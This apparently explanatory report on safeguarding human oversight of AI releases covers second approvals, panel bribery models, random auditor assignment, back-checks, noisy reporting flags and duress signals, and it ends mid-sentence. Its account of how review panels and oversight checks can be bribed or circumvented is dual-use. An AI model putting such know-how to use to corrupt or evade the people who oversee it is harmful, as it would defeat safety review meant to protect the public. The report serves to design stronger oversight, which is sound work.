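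OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October. On 8 October the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press account carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not give a more specific reason.

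The researchers give a different account. Tomek Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

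These statements don't establish who is right, and both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to do their job. If OpenAI's account is correct, the rule serves a relevant purpose, because an employee who could decide alone what to send outside would be a chokepoint for the company's secrets. If the researchers' account is correct, the company removed people who were keeping an outside evaluator informed, and METR's future reviews of OpenAI could suffer even if nobody interferes with METR itself.

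The effect on their former colleagues depends less on who is right. In their letter, the researchers warn that the company's communications about the dismissals have made those colleagues afraid "to speak and operate" as they used to, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). This is the researchers' impression, not a survey of staff, but it is plausible because people who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell what would be safe to say. If a frank conversation with an evaluator carried a 5 per cent risk of dismissal, the invented employee with $1.5 million to lose would face an expected cost of $75,000 with no offsetting reward, so the cautious choice would be to say less.

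The three addressed their letter to several bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. Leadership appoints the advisory group, so only the board committee is well placed to question leadership's decision. An auditor could ask that committee whether it examined the dismissals and what evidence it saw. The auditor should also ask for the written rule on what staff may tell an outside evaluator, and ask the evaluator whether its contacts at the company have become less forthcoming since October.

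## Requiring more than one person: second approvals, panels and votes

A company can require more than one person to agree, so that corrupting one of them isn't enough. This safeguard is useful because the company cannot hide its chief executive or stop strangers from writing to a virologist with a public work address.

A decision can require more than one person in four common ways. Dual approval requires two authorised people to approve an action separately. A majority panel requires more than half of its members to agree, and unanimity requires all of them. A veto lets someone stop an action but not approve it. For example, a safety lead with a veto could halt a release that the chief executive wants, but could not release a model alone.

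### The price of each rule

Suppose n people vote and k approvals are enough. A false pass then takes at least k compromised people. If each has an independent chance p of being compromised, the formula for a combination gate gives the probability:

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

A wrongful stop takes n − k + 1 compromised people, because the remaining k − 1 are too few to approve anything. The same formula works with n − k + 1 in place of k. The table uses a 2 per cent chance of compromise for each person, as in the ten-person example.

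| Rule | False pass | Wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 2% | 2% |
| Two approvers, both needed | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| Three approvers, any two needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Panel of five, any three needed | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| Panel of five, all needed | Under 0.000001% | 9.6% |

Requiring a second approval makes false passes fifty times rarer but raises the chance of a wrongful stop from 2 to about 4 per cent. Adding a third person and letting any two approve makes both errors much rarer than with one approver. Finding the third person is difficult, especially in a field with perhaps five available experts.

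Giving a safety lead the power to stop a release resembles dual approval in that a bad release needs two failures, a compromised approver and a safety lead who doesn't object. But dual approval blocks the release until the second person acts, whereas a power to stop lets it go ahead unless they act. A safety lead may therefore fail to stop a bad release because they are on holiday or behind on email, without anyone bribing them.

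Stopping a release is also easier to undo than approving one. A company can release a model a week late, but it can't take back what a user learned from a dangerous one. This is another reason to let one person stop a release but require two to approve it.

A time limit reduces the damage from a wrongful halt. Suppose any reviewer at Larch's company can halt a release for three days, but extending the halt takes two reviewers. One compromised reviewer can then delay the release by at most three days, provided that nobody can halt the same release twice on the same grounds. The limit must be long enough for someone else to examine the evidence, and in virology that might take weeks.

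### When one cause reaches the whole panel

The figures in the table apply only if whatever corrupts one reviewer does not affect the others, but often it does. An event that compromises several reviewers at once, such as a threat from the employer they share, is called a common cause.

Suppose a tenth of compromises are of this kind and hit the whole panel. Each member still has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised, but 0.2 points of it now come from the shared event and 1.8 from separate ones. For the panel of five:

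P(false pass) = 0.002 + 0.998 × P(at least 3 of 5, at 1.8% each) ≈ 0.0021

That is about 0.2 per cent, roughly 26 times the earlier rate, and nearly all of it comes from the shared event. With the same common cause, adding members barely lowers the false pass rate, which is 0.23 per cent for two required approvers, 0.21 per cent for a panel of five and 0.20 per cent for a panel of nine. Halving the shared part, from a tenth of compromises to a twentieth, lowers the rate for the panel of five to 0.11 per cent. The tenth is an assumption, and the true share could be much larger on a panel whose members all report to one executive.

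Independence therefore matters more than head count. Two red-teamers from the same contractor may both fear losing the contract, and two employees with the same manager may both fear for their bonuses. In the ten-person review, the lead's summary and the manager's choice of panel were also possible common causes.

An auditor can check whether reviewers are independent by listing each one's employer, manager, source of evidence and appointer. A name that appears in every row is a possible common cause of failure. Everyone on an internal panel shares an employer, so one outside reviewer may add more protection than several extra colleagues.

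### Buying a panel for $50

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that a panel can be cheaper to bribe than one person when an outsider can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

Suppose five reviewers vote on a dangerous model, and three votes are enough to release it. Each reviewer would pay $20,000 to prevent the release. A briber privately offers each of them $10 for voting to release, plus $20,000 if that vote is decisive. A vote to release is decisive when exactly two of the other four reviewers also vote to release. The table shows how one reviewer fares.

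| Others voting for release | Reviewer votes against | Reviewer votes for |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | Model stopped: $0 | Model stopped: +$10 |
| Two | Model stopped: $0 | Model released: −$20,000 + $20,010 = +$10 |
| Three or four | Model released: −$20,000 | Model released: −$19,990 |

Voting for release is $10 better in every row, so a reviewer who considers only these sums will vote that way whatever the others do. All five reason the same way, and the model passes 5–0. No single vote is decisive, so the briber owes $50 in total. A sole decider with the same preferences would have wanted more than $20,000. Talking beforehand does not help, because each reviewer still gains by breaking a promise to vote against release.

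Secret voting changes the cost of bribery because a briber who sees only the result can base payment only on the result. The briber must then make three reviewers prefer a release, which costs slightly more than $60,000. Requiring unanimity raises the cost to about $100,000, even when votes are visible, because each reviewer can block the release alone.

The $50 price depends on strong assumptions. The briber must see every vote, and the reviewers must trust the briber to pay $20,000 if it falls due. They must also care only about money and the outcome. In the earlier working paper, Dal Bó (2004) also considers voters who are deterred by the bad vote itself, for example by guilt or a damaged reputation. If each of the five would need $5,000 to make up for that, the cheapest bribe totals about $25,000.

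Simpler offers can also be cheap. *Buying voters* (2024) analyses a fixed payment for each favourable vote. A member accepts if the payment exceeds their loss from the outcome multiplied by the chance that their vote is decisive. A reviewer who would lose $20,000 from the outcome but sees only a 10 per cent chance that their vote is decisive would accept any payment above $2,000.

All this is theory, and nobody has reported such an offer to an AI review panel. Dal Bó suggests that the theory may help explain why some interest groups get political favours so cheaply, and cites American data in which the benefits averaged around 10,000 times the spending. That ratio could have other explanations.

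The theory still gives a company good reason to hide individual votes from outsiders and from managers who want a release. The company should also keep the vote count confidential, because a 5–0 result reveals how everybody voted. Reviewers should not be able to prove how they voted, for example with a photograph of the screen, because a briber who collects photographs from all five can reconstruct the vote.

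Secret voting makes it harder to hold a careless reviewer to account. Dal Bó favours public votes when voters answer individually to people who can tell a good vote from a bad one, and secret votes otherwise. The public cannot see most evidence about biological weapons, so it cannot judge these votes well. An auditor or a board committee with access to that evidence could keep a sealed record of how each reviewer voted.

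Dal Bó also considers letting a committee hold a secret ballot, before it decides, on switching to unanimity. If any one of the five reviewers can trigger the switch, capturing the panel costs the full $100,000, but unanimity gives every reviewer a veto. If all five must agree to switch, the briber can block it by bribing one reviewer for about $20,000.

### A decision by five votes to four

The pairs figure skating event at the 2002 Winter Olympics is a real case of a decisive vote under pressure. Nine judges placed a Russian pair ahead of a Canadian pair by five votes to four, so any one of the five could have reversed the result. According to the referee's account in Sports Illustrated's *Thorny Issue* (2002), the French judge broke down at a routine review meeting the next day and said that the head of her national federation had told her which pair to put first.

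The judge later told a French newspaper that she had voted according to her conscience, and the federation head denied any wrongdoing. The International Skating Union heard 13 witnesses and banned both for three years, according to CBS News' *French Skategate Pair Frozen Out*. Deseret News' *French judge chief suspended* reports that the union found she had voted on his orders and had failed to report the pressure. Both planned to appeal. The Canadians had already received a second gold medal, and the scandal led to a new judging system.

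One tainted vote could have decided the result, although the federation head had argued that there could be human error, "but not five humans and five errors". The referee thought the contest was close, and the other four judges in the majority may honestly have preferred the Russians. The ninth judge decides the result when the other eight split 4–4. That would happen 27 per cent of the time if each of the eight were equally likely to choose either pair, but only 0.5 per cent of the time if each had a 90 per cent chance of choosing the better pair.

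Pressure on one panel member therefore works mainly in close cases. Decisions about capability thresholds are often close, because companies hold long discussions about models whose test results are unclear. Someone who wants to influence a panel can wait for a close case.

The nine judges came from nine countries but were less independent than that suggests. The heads of the French and Russian federations could choose which of their countries' judges went to the Olympics. Sports Illustrated also reported that many judges from former Soviet republics lived in Moscow or St Petersburg and had trained in Russia. Because the votes were visible, a federation could check whether its judge had voted as instructed.

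Many people suspected that France had traded its vote in pairs skating for a Russian vote in ice dancing. Two team leads who approve each other's work could make a similar trade without any payment. An auditor can look for colleagues who regularly approve each other's requests and never refuse one.

### Existing two-person rules

NIST, the US standards agency, has a control for dual authorisation in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. The control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised people to approve certain commands or actions. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to consider the risk of delay where public safety needs an immediate response. Each organisation chooses which actions the rule covers, so whoever writes that list belongs on the map of chokepoints.

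The catalogue also lists dual authorisation for audit records, system changes, the destruction of backups and the wiping of storage media. These controls concern computer systems, but an AI company could also require two people to approve recording a model as below a capability threshold.

Separation of duties, a related control, divides a job so that nobody can abuse all of it alone. For example, staff who manage access permissions should not also manage audit functions, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. At Larch's company, this would mean the engineer who maintains the scoring script cannot edit the log of changes to it.

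The reason to require a second person is that two people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone, as the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* explains. Where an agency can't divide the roles, Missouri's standard requires other measures, such as stricter vetting and more auditing. These measures are useful for small AI companies and for fields with only one specialist.

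Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

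An amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026 sets the rule's start date at 2 December 2027. Under the Council of the EU's text (2026), systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Act requires little independence between the two people. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, they may work for the same organisation, one may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of their separate checks can be enough. Both also start from the same software match, so they can make the same mistake if they trust it too readily. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests that range from simple checklists to costly studies of whether oversight works. A log with two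 confirmations would probably pass a checklist even if the second person spent two seconds on the case.

### Two people for the weights, perhaps one for the judgement

AI companies publish multi-party rules for access to model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. OpenAI lists multi-party approval among the access controls on its unreleased weights. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for temporary access to weights. Staff would get access only after giving a reason, using a hardware key and getting an employee's approval.

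OpenAI's governance framework contains no similar rule for the judgement that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic's two signatures on its risk reports are probably the closest published equivalent, but they cover the finished report, not each judgement in it. Outsiders can't tell what Google requires. Someone may therefore need help from only one employee to get a false finding that a model is safe, compared with two to steal a copy of it.

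Banerjee and Aarne would extend multi-party approval to putting a model into production, changing training data and updating the filters that remove bad data. They also want someone to verify independently that the model in use is the one the company approved. They concede that many of their security measures slow staff down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Dividing up knowledge of the filters also concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system.

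### How second approvals fail

The most familiar failure is rubber-stamping, in which the second person signs without checking. If that person properly examines a share r of cases, the chance of a false pass is:

P(false pass) = p × (1 − r × (1 − p))

If p is 2 per cent and the second signer examines one case in five, the chance of a wrongful approval is 1.6 per cent, only slightly better than the 2 per cent for a single approver. The chance of a wrongful stop is still about 4 per cent, because a compromised signer can refuse at any time. The company takes on all the drawbacks of a second signature for about a fifth of the benefit.

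Some second signers lack the knowledge to check what they are approving. NIST's *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* requires both approvers of a system change to have the skills to judge whether it is correct. By that standard, a lawyer's signature on a virology assessment would not count as a second approval.

A second signer who sees only the first one's summary is in the same position as the officers in the Larch example, and the chance of a false pass is again 2 per cent or more. The remedy, as with code review, is for the second signer to write a conclusion from the raw evidence before opening the summary.

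The delay depends on how many approvals are required and whether reviewers work at the same time. Suppose each reviewer is equally likely to take any time up to ten days. One reviewer then takes five days on average. Two take an average of 6.7 days if they start together and ten if they work one after the other. If five reviewers start together, getting all five approvals takes 8.3 days on average, and getting three takes five days. But a panel that acts on its third approval decides without its two slowest members, who may be the ones reading most carefully.

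Shared responsibility can also make people less careful. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 90 per cent of dangerous faults. If a second reviewer joins and each relaxes to 60 per cent, expecting the other to catch the rest, together they catch 84 per cent (1 − 0.4²). The pair does worse than the lone reviewer whenever both fall below about 68 per cent. There seem to be no public figures on how much AI evaluators relax in pairs. NIST's rule makes both people accountable for the change, and a company can do the same by recording what each person examined.

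### Decisions that justify a second person

A second required approval reduces one error and increases the other by the same amount, p(1 − p). Leaving aside the reviewers' time, it is therefore worth having when:

d × H > (1 − d) × C

Here d is the share of cases that are dangerous, H is the harm from a false pass, and C is the cost of a wrongful stop. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, a second signature pays for itself only if the harm is more than 99 times the cost. If a wrongful stop costs Larch's company $10 million, a false pass would have to do more than $990 million of damage. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm at about that level, as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

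Most decisions at an AI company carry far smaller stakes. The table suggests where a second person is worth the cost.

| Decision | People needed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a model below a biological or chemical threshold | Two specialists, working separately | A mistake could kill people, and users are unlikely to reveal it |
| Releasing a model | Two, neither of whom can dismiss the other | Releases are rare and can usually wait a day |
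| Dropping a safety test or editing an AI grader's instructions | Two, one from another team | One change can affect thousands of judgements |
| Choosing the members of a review panel | Two | The person who appoints the panel may control its votes |
| Closing a report of a threat to life | Two | The possible victim cannot appeal |
| Stopping a release | One, for a limited time | Speed matters, and others can reverse it |
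| Labelling an ordinary answer or closing a minor misuse report | One | There are too many for two people to check each one |

When deciding which cases need a second reader, the number of cases matters as much as the stakes. If one reviewer closes 400 misuse reports a month and 10 of them involve a threat to life, having a second person read those 10 adds only 2.5 per cent to the reading. Having a second person read all 400 would double it, and within weeks that person would probably start approving the first reviewer's decisions without properly checking them.

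## Random assignment, concealed identity and repeat checks

The strongest field evidence on how to keep paid reviewers honest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, without requiring a second person on every decision.

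### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than proper measurements would have cost at most plants, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

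The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, spent two years under a new system that randomly assigned each plant an auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

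Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the old system's readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new system cut this by 80 per cent, to about 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so the new system attracting more honest firms can't explain the improvement.

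Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, though every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody rechecks the readings, a plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor, and if plants choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency.

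### What carries over to AI evaluators

AI companies choose their outside evaluators much as the plants did, so random assignment would address the same conflict of interest. A central pool of money would do less, because evaluators also depend on the companies for access. METR took no payment for its autumn work at Anthropic but still depended on the company in this way. Whoever ran the pool would also have to guarantee access for the assigned evaluator.

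Back-checks are easier for AI in one way, because a stored model and saved transcripts stay the same, while a plant's emissions vary from day to day. But the results are harder to interpret. The engineering colleges measured the same chemicals with the same methods, whereas a second virologist can only offer another opinion on whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. If the two virologists disagree, either could be right.

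Paying for accuracy is risky when the task calls for expert judgement. A virologist who earns more for matching the back-checker has a reason to write what a typical colleague would write and leave out the unusual concerns she was hired to raise. Paying for accuracy is more promising for annotation tasks with clear right answers.

Scale is another obstacle. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and an auditor spent about three days a year at each plant. METR's review of one company took 27 person-weeks. Where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. Longer assignments would spread that learning time over more work, but they would also give a briber longer to work on people whose names are known.

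The plants cleaned up because an honest report could lead to a penalty. Anthropic's external reviewers cannot delay a release, so more honest reviews might change an AI company's behaviour less.

India has since adopted part of the design nationally. In August 2025, its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) published rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. However, the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and another clause still provides for audits assigned by the project's developer. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could damage the auditors' credibility. A similar rule for AI would need to prevent a company from hiring its own evaluator alongside the assigned one and publicising the more favourable report.

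### Drawing the panel from a larger pool

Suppose 50 people are qualified to review a kind of case, a panel of three decides by majority, and an outsider has bought two of the 50. If those two sit on a fixed panel, they decide every case. If the company draws a new panel each time, there are 19,600 possible panels, and only 48 of them contain both:

P(both on the panel) = 48 / 19,600 ≈ 0.24%

To have an even chance of controlling the majority, the outsider would need to buy 25 people instead of two.

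The protection falls quickly as the pool gets smaller. For a pool of N people, the chance that both sit on the panel is 6/(N(N − 1)). The right-hand column matters if any one reviewer can block a case.

| Qualified reviewers | Both bought reviewers on the panel | At least one on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24% | 12% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 28% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 53% |
| 5 | 30% | 90% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

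These figures apply only if the outsider has to pay before the draw. If the three names circulate a week before the meeting, the outsider can approach just those three. So the company should draw the panel as late as it can and share the names only with people who need them.

Redraws are another weakness, because someone who could discard a panel and try again would have a 22 per cent chance of getting both bought reviewers at least once in 100 attempts. Whoever runs the draw could then become the same kind of chokepoint as the manager who appointed the panel in the ten-person review. As one remedy, an auditor could hold a numbered list of reviewers, fixed in advance, and a later public lottery result could pick the numbers. The company can then allow a redraw only for a recorded reason, such as a conflict of interest.

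Random assignment helps most when the same matter comes up repeatedly. Suppose Larch's company now has ten misuse reviewers, and a fraudster has bribed one of them. Six victims complain about the fraudster's account. If each complaint goes to a random reviewer, the chance that the bribed one gets all six is one in a million. But many queues would send later complaints to whoever handled the first, because that person knows the case. Under that rule, the chance rises to 10 per cent.

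### Checking a tenth of the work

A back-check takes the opposite approach, since the company lets the reviewer decide alone and looks again afterwards. If it rechecks a random tenth of the items, and a recheck always exposes a falsified one, the chance of catching someone who falsifies n items is:

P(caught) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance of detection is about 88 per cent for 20 falsified items and 10 per cent for one. The annotator with $1,200 to lose would therefore want more than about $1,050 to falsify 20 labels, but might falsify a single label for a little over $120.

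A uniform sample is unlikely to catch the falsification of one particular item, so the company should not sample uniformly. In the invented set of 100,000 comparisons, rechecking a tenth means 10,000 rechecks. The company could use 500 of them to recheck every comparison on the dangerous subject and still recheck 9.5 per cent of the rest.

The 88 per cent figure also assumes that a false answer is unmistakable. If honest annotators are right 80 per cent of the time, a single mismatch doesn't prove falsification. Suppose an annotator labels 200 items and the company rechecks 20. It should expect about four mistakes if the annotator is honest, and between five and six if the annotator deliberately falsified 20 of the 200. Chance could easily explain that difference. On unclear items, back-checks can reveal a pattern over many months, or supply data for the models that estimate each annotator's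 reliability, but they won't show that a particular answer was deliberately false.

Back-checkers can be corrupted too. Duflo and colleagues warn that theirs might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors. In Gujarat the back-checkers came from institutions that would never audit the same plants themselves, which removed one opportunity for trading favours. An AI company can also hide a few deliberately mislabelled items among the real ones to see whether the back-checker reports them.

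### What secrecy did to figure skating

After the 2002 Olympic scandal, figure skating tried to make its judges harder to bribe or instruct. The sport stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, and a computer randomly selected the judges whose marks would count. Secret voting on a review panel follows the same reasoning.

The draw itself was weak because it discarded only a quarter of the judges, which left most bribes worth paying. At the 2006 Winter Olympics, twelve judges marked each performance and nine judges' marks counted, so a bribed judge's marks had a 75 per cent chance of counting. If two judges were bribed, there was a 55 per cent chance that both their marks would count, compared with a 0.24 per cent chance that two bribed people would both be drawn for the panel of three from 50.

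The economist Eric Zitzewitz later tested whether the reform had worked. Outsiders could no longer see individual judges' marks, so he compared the scores of skaters with and without a judge from their own country on the panel. Skaters with a compatriot judge had an advantage before the reform and a slightly larger one afterwards. This measure combines the judge's own bias with any votes the judge gained by trading with others. The reform also replaced the whole scoring system, so the increase can't be attributed to secrecy alone. Still, the reform does not seem to have achieved its aim.

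One explanation is that secrecy protected biased judges from journalists, fans and statisticians as much as it protected honest judges from their federations. Secrecy also didn't change how judges were selected, and a federation that picks a judge it expects to be loyal doesn't need to see the marks. In earlier work, Zitzewitz had found that biased judges were more likely to be chosen for the Olympics in figure skating, where national federations chose the judges, but less likely in ski jumping, where a central body chose them.

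In 2016 the skating union's members voted to end anonymous judging, as IFS Magazine's *Jan Dijkema* reports. At the 2026 Winter Olympics, a French couple won the ice dance. Newsday (2026) reports that the French judge favoured them by nearly eight points in the free dance, and that the American couple would have won without that judge's scores. The union said it had full confidence in the scoring and that a range of marks was normal. The judge may well have been sincere, but under the anonymous system outsiders could not have asked whether that judge was biased.

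AI companies face the same trade-off. Concealing how each reviewer voted stops a briber from verifying a vote, but it also stops colleagues and the public from noticing a reviewer who always leans the same way. A sealed record of individual votes helps only if the auditor who holds it looks for such patterns. Skating is moving toward this kind of check. At its 2026 congress, the ISU, the sport's governing body, heard about work on data-driven analysis of judging.

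Random assignment makes such an analysis much fairer, because every reviewer gets a similar mix of cases. Suppose misuse reviewers normally dismiss 90 per cent of reports, and one dismisses 388 out of 400 instead of the expected 360. If the company assigned the cases at random, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the reviewer or a manager picked them, the high figure might only mean that the cases were easy.

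### Reports that nobody can trace

Concealing a name does not help if the response to a report reveals who made it. If only one tester worked on a model and the company suddenly orders more tests, everyone knows who spoke. In 2018, the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel published a theory in which a wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate against an informant. If the organisation acts only when someone has complained, any action exposes the informant, and the threat may be enough to keep people silent. The economists' solution is for the organisation to act sometimes even when nobody has complained.

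In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested a version of this idea at two plants of a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For some workers, chosen at random, answers were recorded unchanged. For others, the system kept every "yes" and changed a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". The interviewers explained this beforehand, so workers knew that a recorded "yes" would not prove they had said it.

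| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points (45%) |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) |

The researchers could still calculate how many workers had really said "yes", because they knew how much noise they had added:

true share = (recorded share − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2)

If 28 per cent of the records show complaints, the true share is 10 per cent. Only about 36 per cent of the recorded complaints are genuine, so a supervisor who punished everyone with a complaint on record would mostly punish people who had not complained.

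The percentages are large partly because few workers complained when asked directly, but an extra four or five workers in every hundred is a substantial change. Some of that change could come from reassurance, since the interviewers also told these workers that the system made it safe to report. Friendly conversation beforehand and not asking which team the worker was on had much weaker effects.

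The method depends on interviewers following the procedure and on workers believing the explanation. Boudreau and colleagues had to discard all 101 surveys from one interviewer who did not follow the procedure for entering answers. In an older technique, which requires less trust in the interviewer, respondents roll a die in private and say "yes" on certain numbers whatever the truth is. But worried respondents often say "no" regardless of the die, which makes a "yes" incriminating again.

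An AI company could add the noise to requests for a second look. Suppose reviewers at Larch's company complete 100 routine reviews and have concerns about five. The system flags those five and a random fifth of the other 95, which makes 24 second looks. A manager who resents the delay can't tell which flags came from a person. The 19 random second looks also serve as back-checks on reviews that found nothing, at the same rate as in Gujarat.

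The flag has to be a bare "yes", since a written explanation would show that somebody wrote it. The second examiner therefore has to find the problem again from the saved transcripts. The noise protects only reviewers who report a concern. Every reported concern produces a flag, so a briber who can see the flags can tell from a missing one that the reviewer reported nothing. Suppressing some real flags would remove this proof but let dangerous cases through, so it is better to keep the list of flags away from anyone who might pass it on.

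The Bangladeshi results are also evidence against requiring two complaints before anyone acts. Among teams where at least one surveyed worker reported sexual harassment, only 8 per cent had a second worker who reported it. Similarly, if only one tester is equipped to notice a dangerous ability, there will be only one flag.

### Why release decisions are different

All these methods work better on decisions that repeat. A company that handles thousands of labels or hundreds of misuse reports can assign them at random, recheck a sample and compare people's records. A few random flags do little harm at that volume. Someone who wants to corrupt the results usually has to do so more than once, which gives the company more chances to notice.

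A second approval suits release decisions better than random methods do, because these decisions happen only a few times a year and the people who make them are publicly known. If one in ten decisions were back-checked at random, an officer who approved one dangerous model would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping the check. A company also wouldn't want to hold up a fifth of its acceptable releases at random to protect whoever objected to unacceptable ones. Random methods can still protect the evidence behind the decision, for example by assigning transcripts to specialists at random.

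### When there are too few specialists

In the earlier invented estimate, five experts were available for each kind of biological or chemical weapon. If two of them were bribed, a random panel of three would include both 30 per cent of the time. Concealing who is on the panel also works poorly, because an outsider can approach all five, and people in such a small field may recognise each other's writing.

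Adding generalists to the pool weakens the review, even though it makes the draw look better. If a pool has five virologists and 45 other scientists, a random panel of three will include no virologist 72 per cent of the time. The company should draw within each speciality, even though each has few reviewers.

If all the AI companies shared a list of experts, an outside body could assign them, so that no company always got the one it preferred. The list would not increase the number of virologists, however, and it would make the outside body an attractive target. The companies would also first have to agree on security clearance and confidentiality.

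Two specialists are enough for a useful back-check if the company randomly chooses which material they both read, instead of randomly choosing the reviewers. Suppose two virologists have 40 transcripts to assess. Each gets 24, including eight that both receive, and neither knows which eight. Total reading rises by a fifth, from 40 transcripts to 48. If one virologist hides what she found in four of her 24, there is an 83 per cent chance that the other has read at least one of them. If she hides only one, the chance is 33 per cent, so both should read any transcript that looks especially dangerous.

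With only one specialist, reviews can't be assigned at random or compared with another specialist's. Random flags still give that person some cover, because the computer might have asked for the second look, but the cover weakens with each flag. If the computer flags a fifth of clean reviews, the chance that it flags three in a row is 0.8 per cent, so after three consecutive flags nobody would believe that the specialist had raised none of them. The second look also needs a second specialist, even if one becomes available only months later.

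## Protecting the people who still decide, and testing the new design

Some chokepoints remain even after a company has shared out every decision it can. For example, only one virologist may have the right clearance, an engineer may have to shut down a model before anyone else is awake, or the law may assign a decision to a single official. The company can still make it harder to pressure these people and easier to help them.

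There seem to be no published trials of such protections at AI companies. Most of the evidence comes from government security, banking and laboratory experiments. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy", which is notable because Martin used to run the British government's authority on personnel security.

### Vetting, and support afterwards

Vetting before someone starts work can reveal a false identity, a criminal record or large debts. But Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, so a clean check at hiring is weak evidence that someone will still be trustworthy in their third year. Certain personality traits, such as narcissism, are associated with only a slightly higher risk, so they are a poor reason to turn away a virologist when so few people can do the job.

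American government agencies therefore keep checking people after hiring them. Pistillo and colleagues list continuous vetting, monitoring of activity on classified networks, and early contact with people who seem to be heading towards a harmful act. Early contact is probably the most useful of these for an AI company. A reviewer with gambling debts may need a loan and some time off more than an investigation. If the company fires the reviewer, others with debts will learn to hide them.

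### Money, home addresses and threats

Reviewers should declare shares, debts and outside work that could affect their decisions, but declaring an interest doesn't remove it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers earned more if other people overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who did not. When a reviewer declares an interest, someone else should therefore make the decision or, if nobody else can, an outsider should reread the evidence later.

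A ban on trading and betting is simpler. It should cover anyone who can affect a release or learn its date early, including contractors. There seems to be no evidence on how well such bans work at AI companies.

Home addresses are hard to make private again once they have spread. In 2020 a gunman killed a federal judge's son at her home in New Jersey, and two years later Congress passed a law that lets federal judges have their addresses removed from websites. The law doesn't cover AI evaluators. A company can pay for a removal service before it publishes a reviewer's name. This costs little, but it won't stop someone who already has the address.

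A silent duress signal lets a person ask for help while appearing to obey. Some burglar alarms accept a second code that switches off the siren but calls the police. A reviewer could similarly have a second way to approve a case, which looks normal on the screen but alerts two trained colleagues. Those colleagues must then stop the approval without revealing who raised the alarm.

Random second looks can provide cover. Suppose the company already rechecks a fifth of clean reviews, and an attacker thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the reviewer will signal. If a recheck follows, the chance that the reviewer caused it is:

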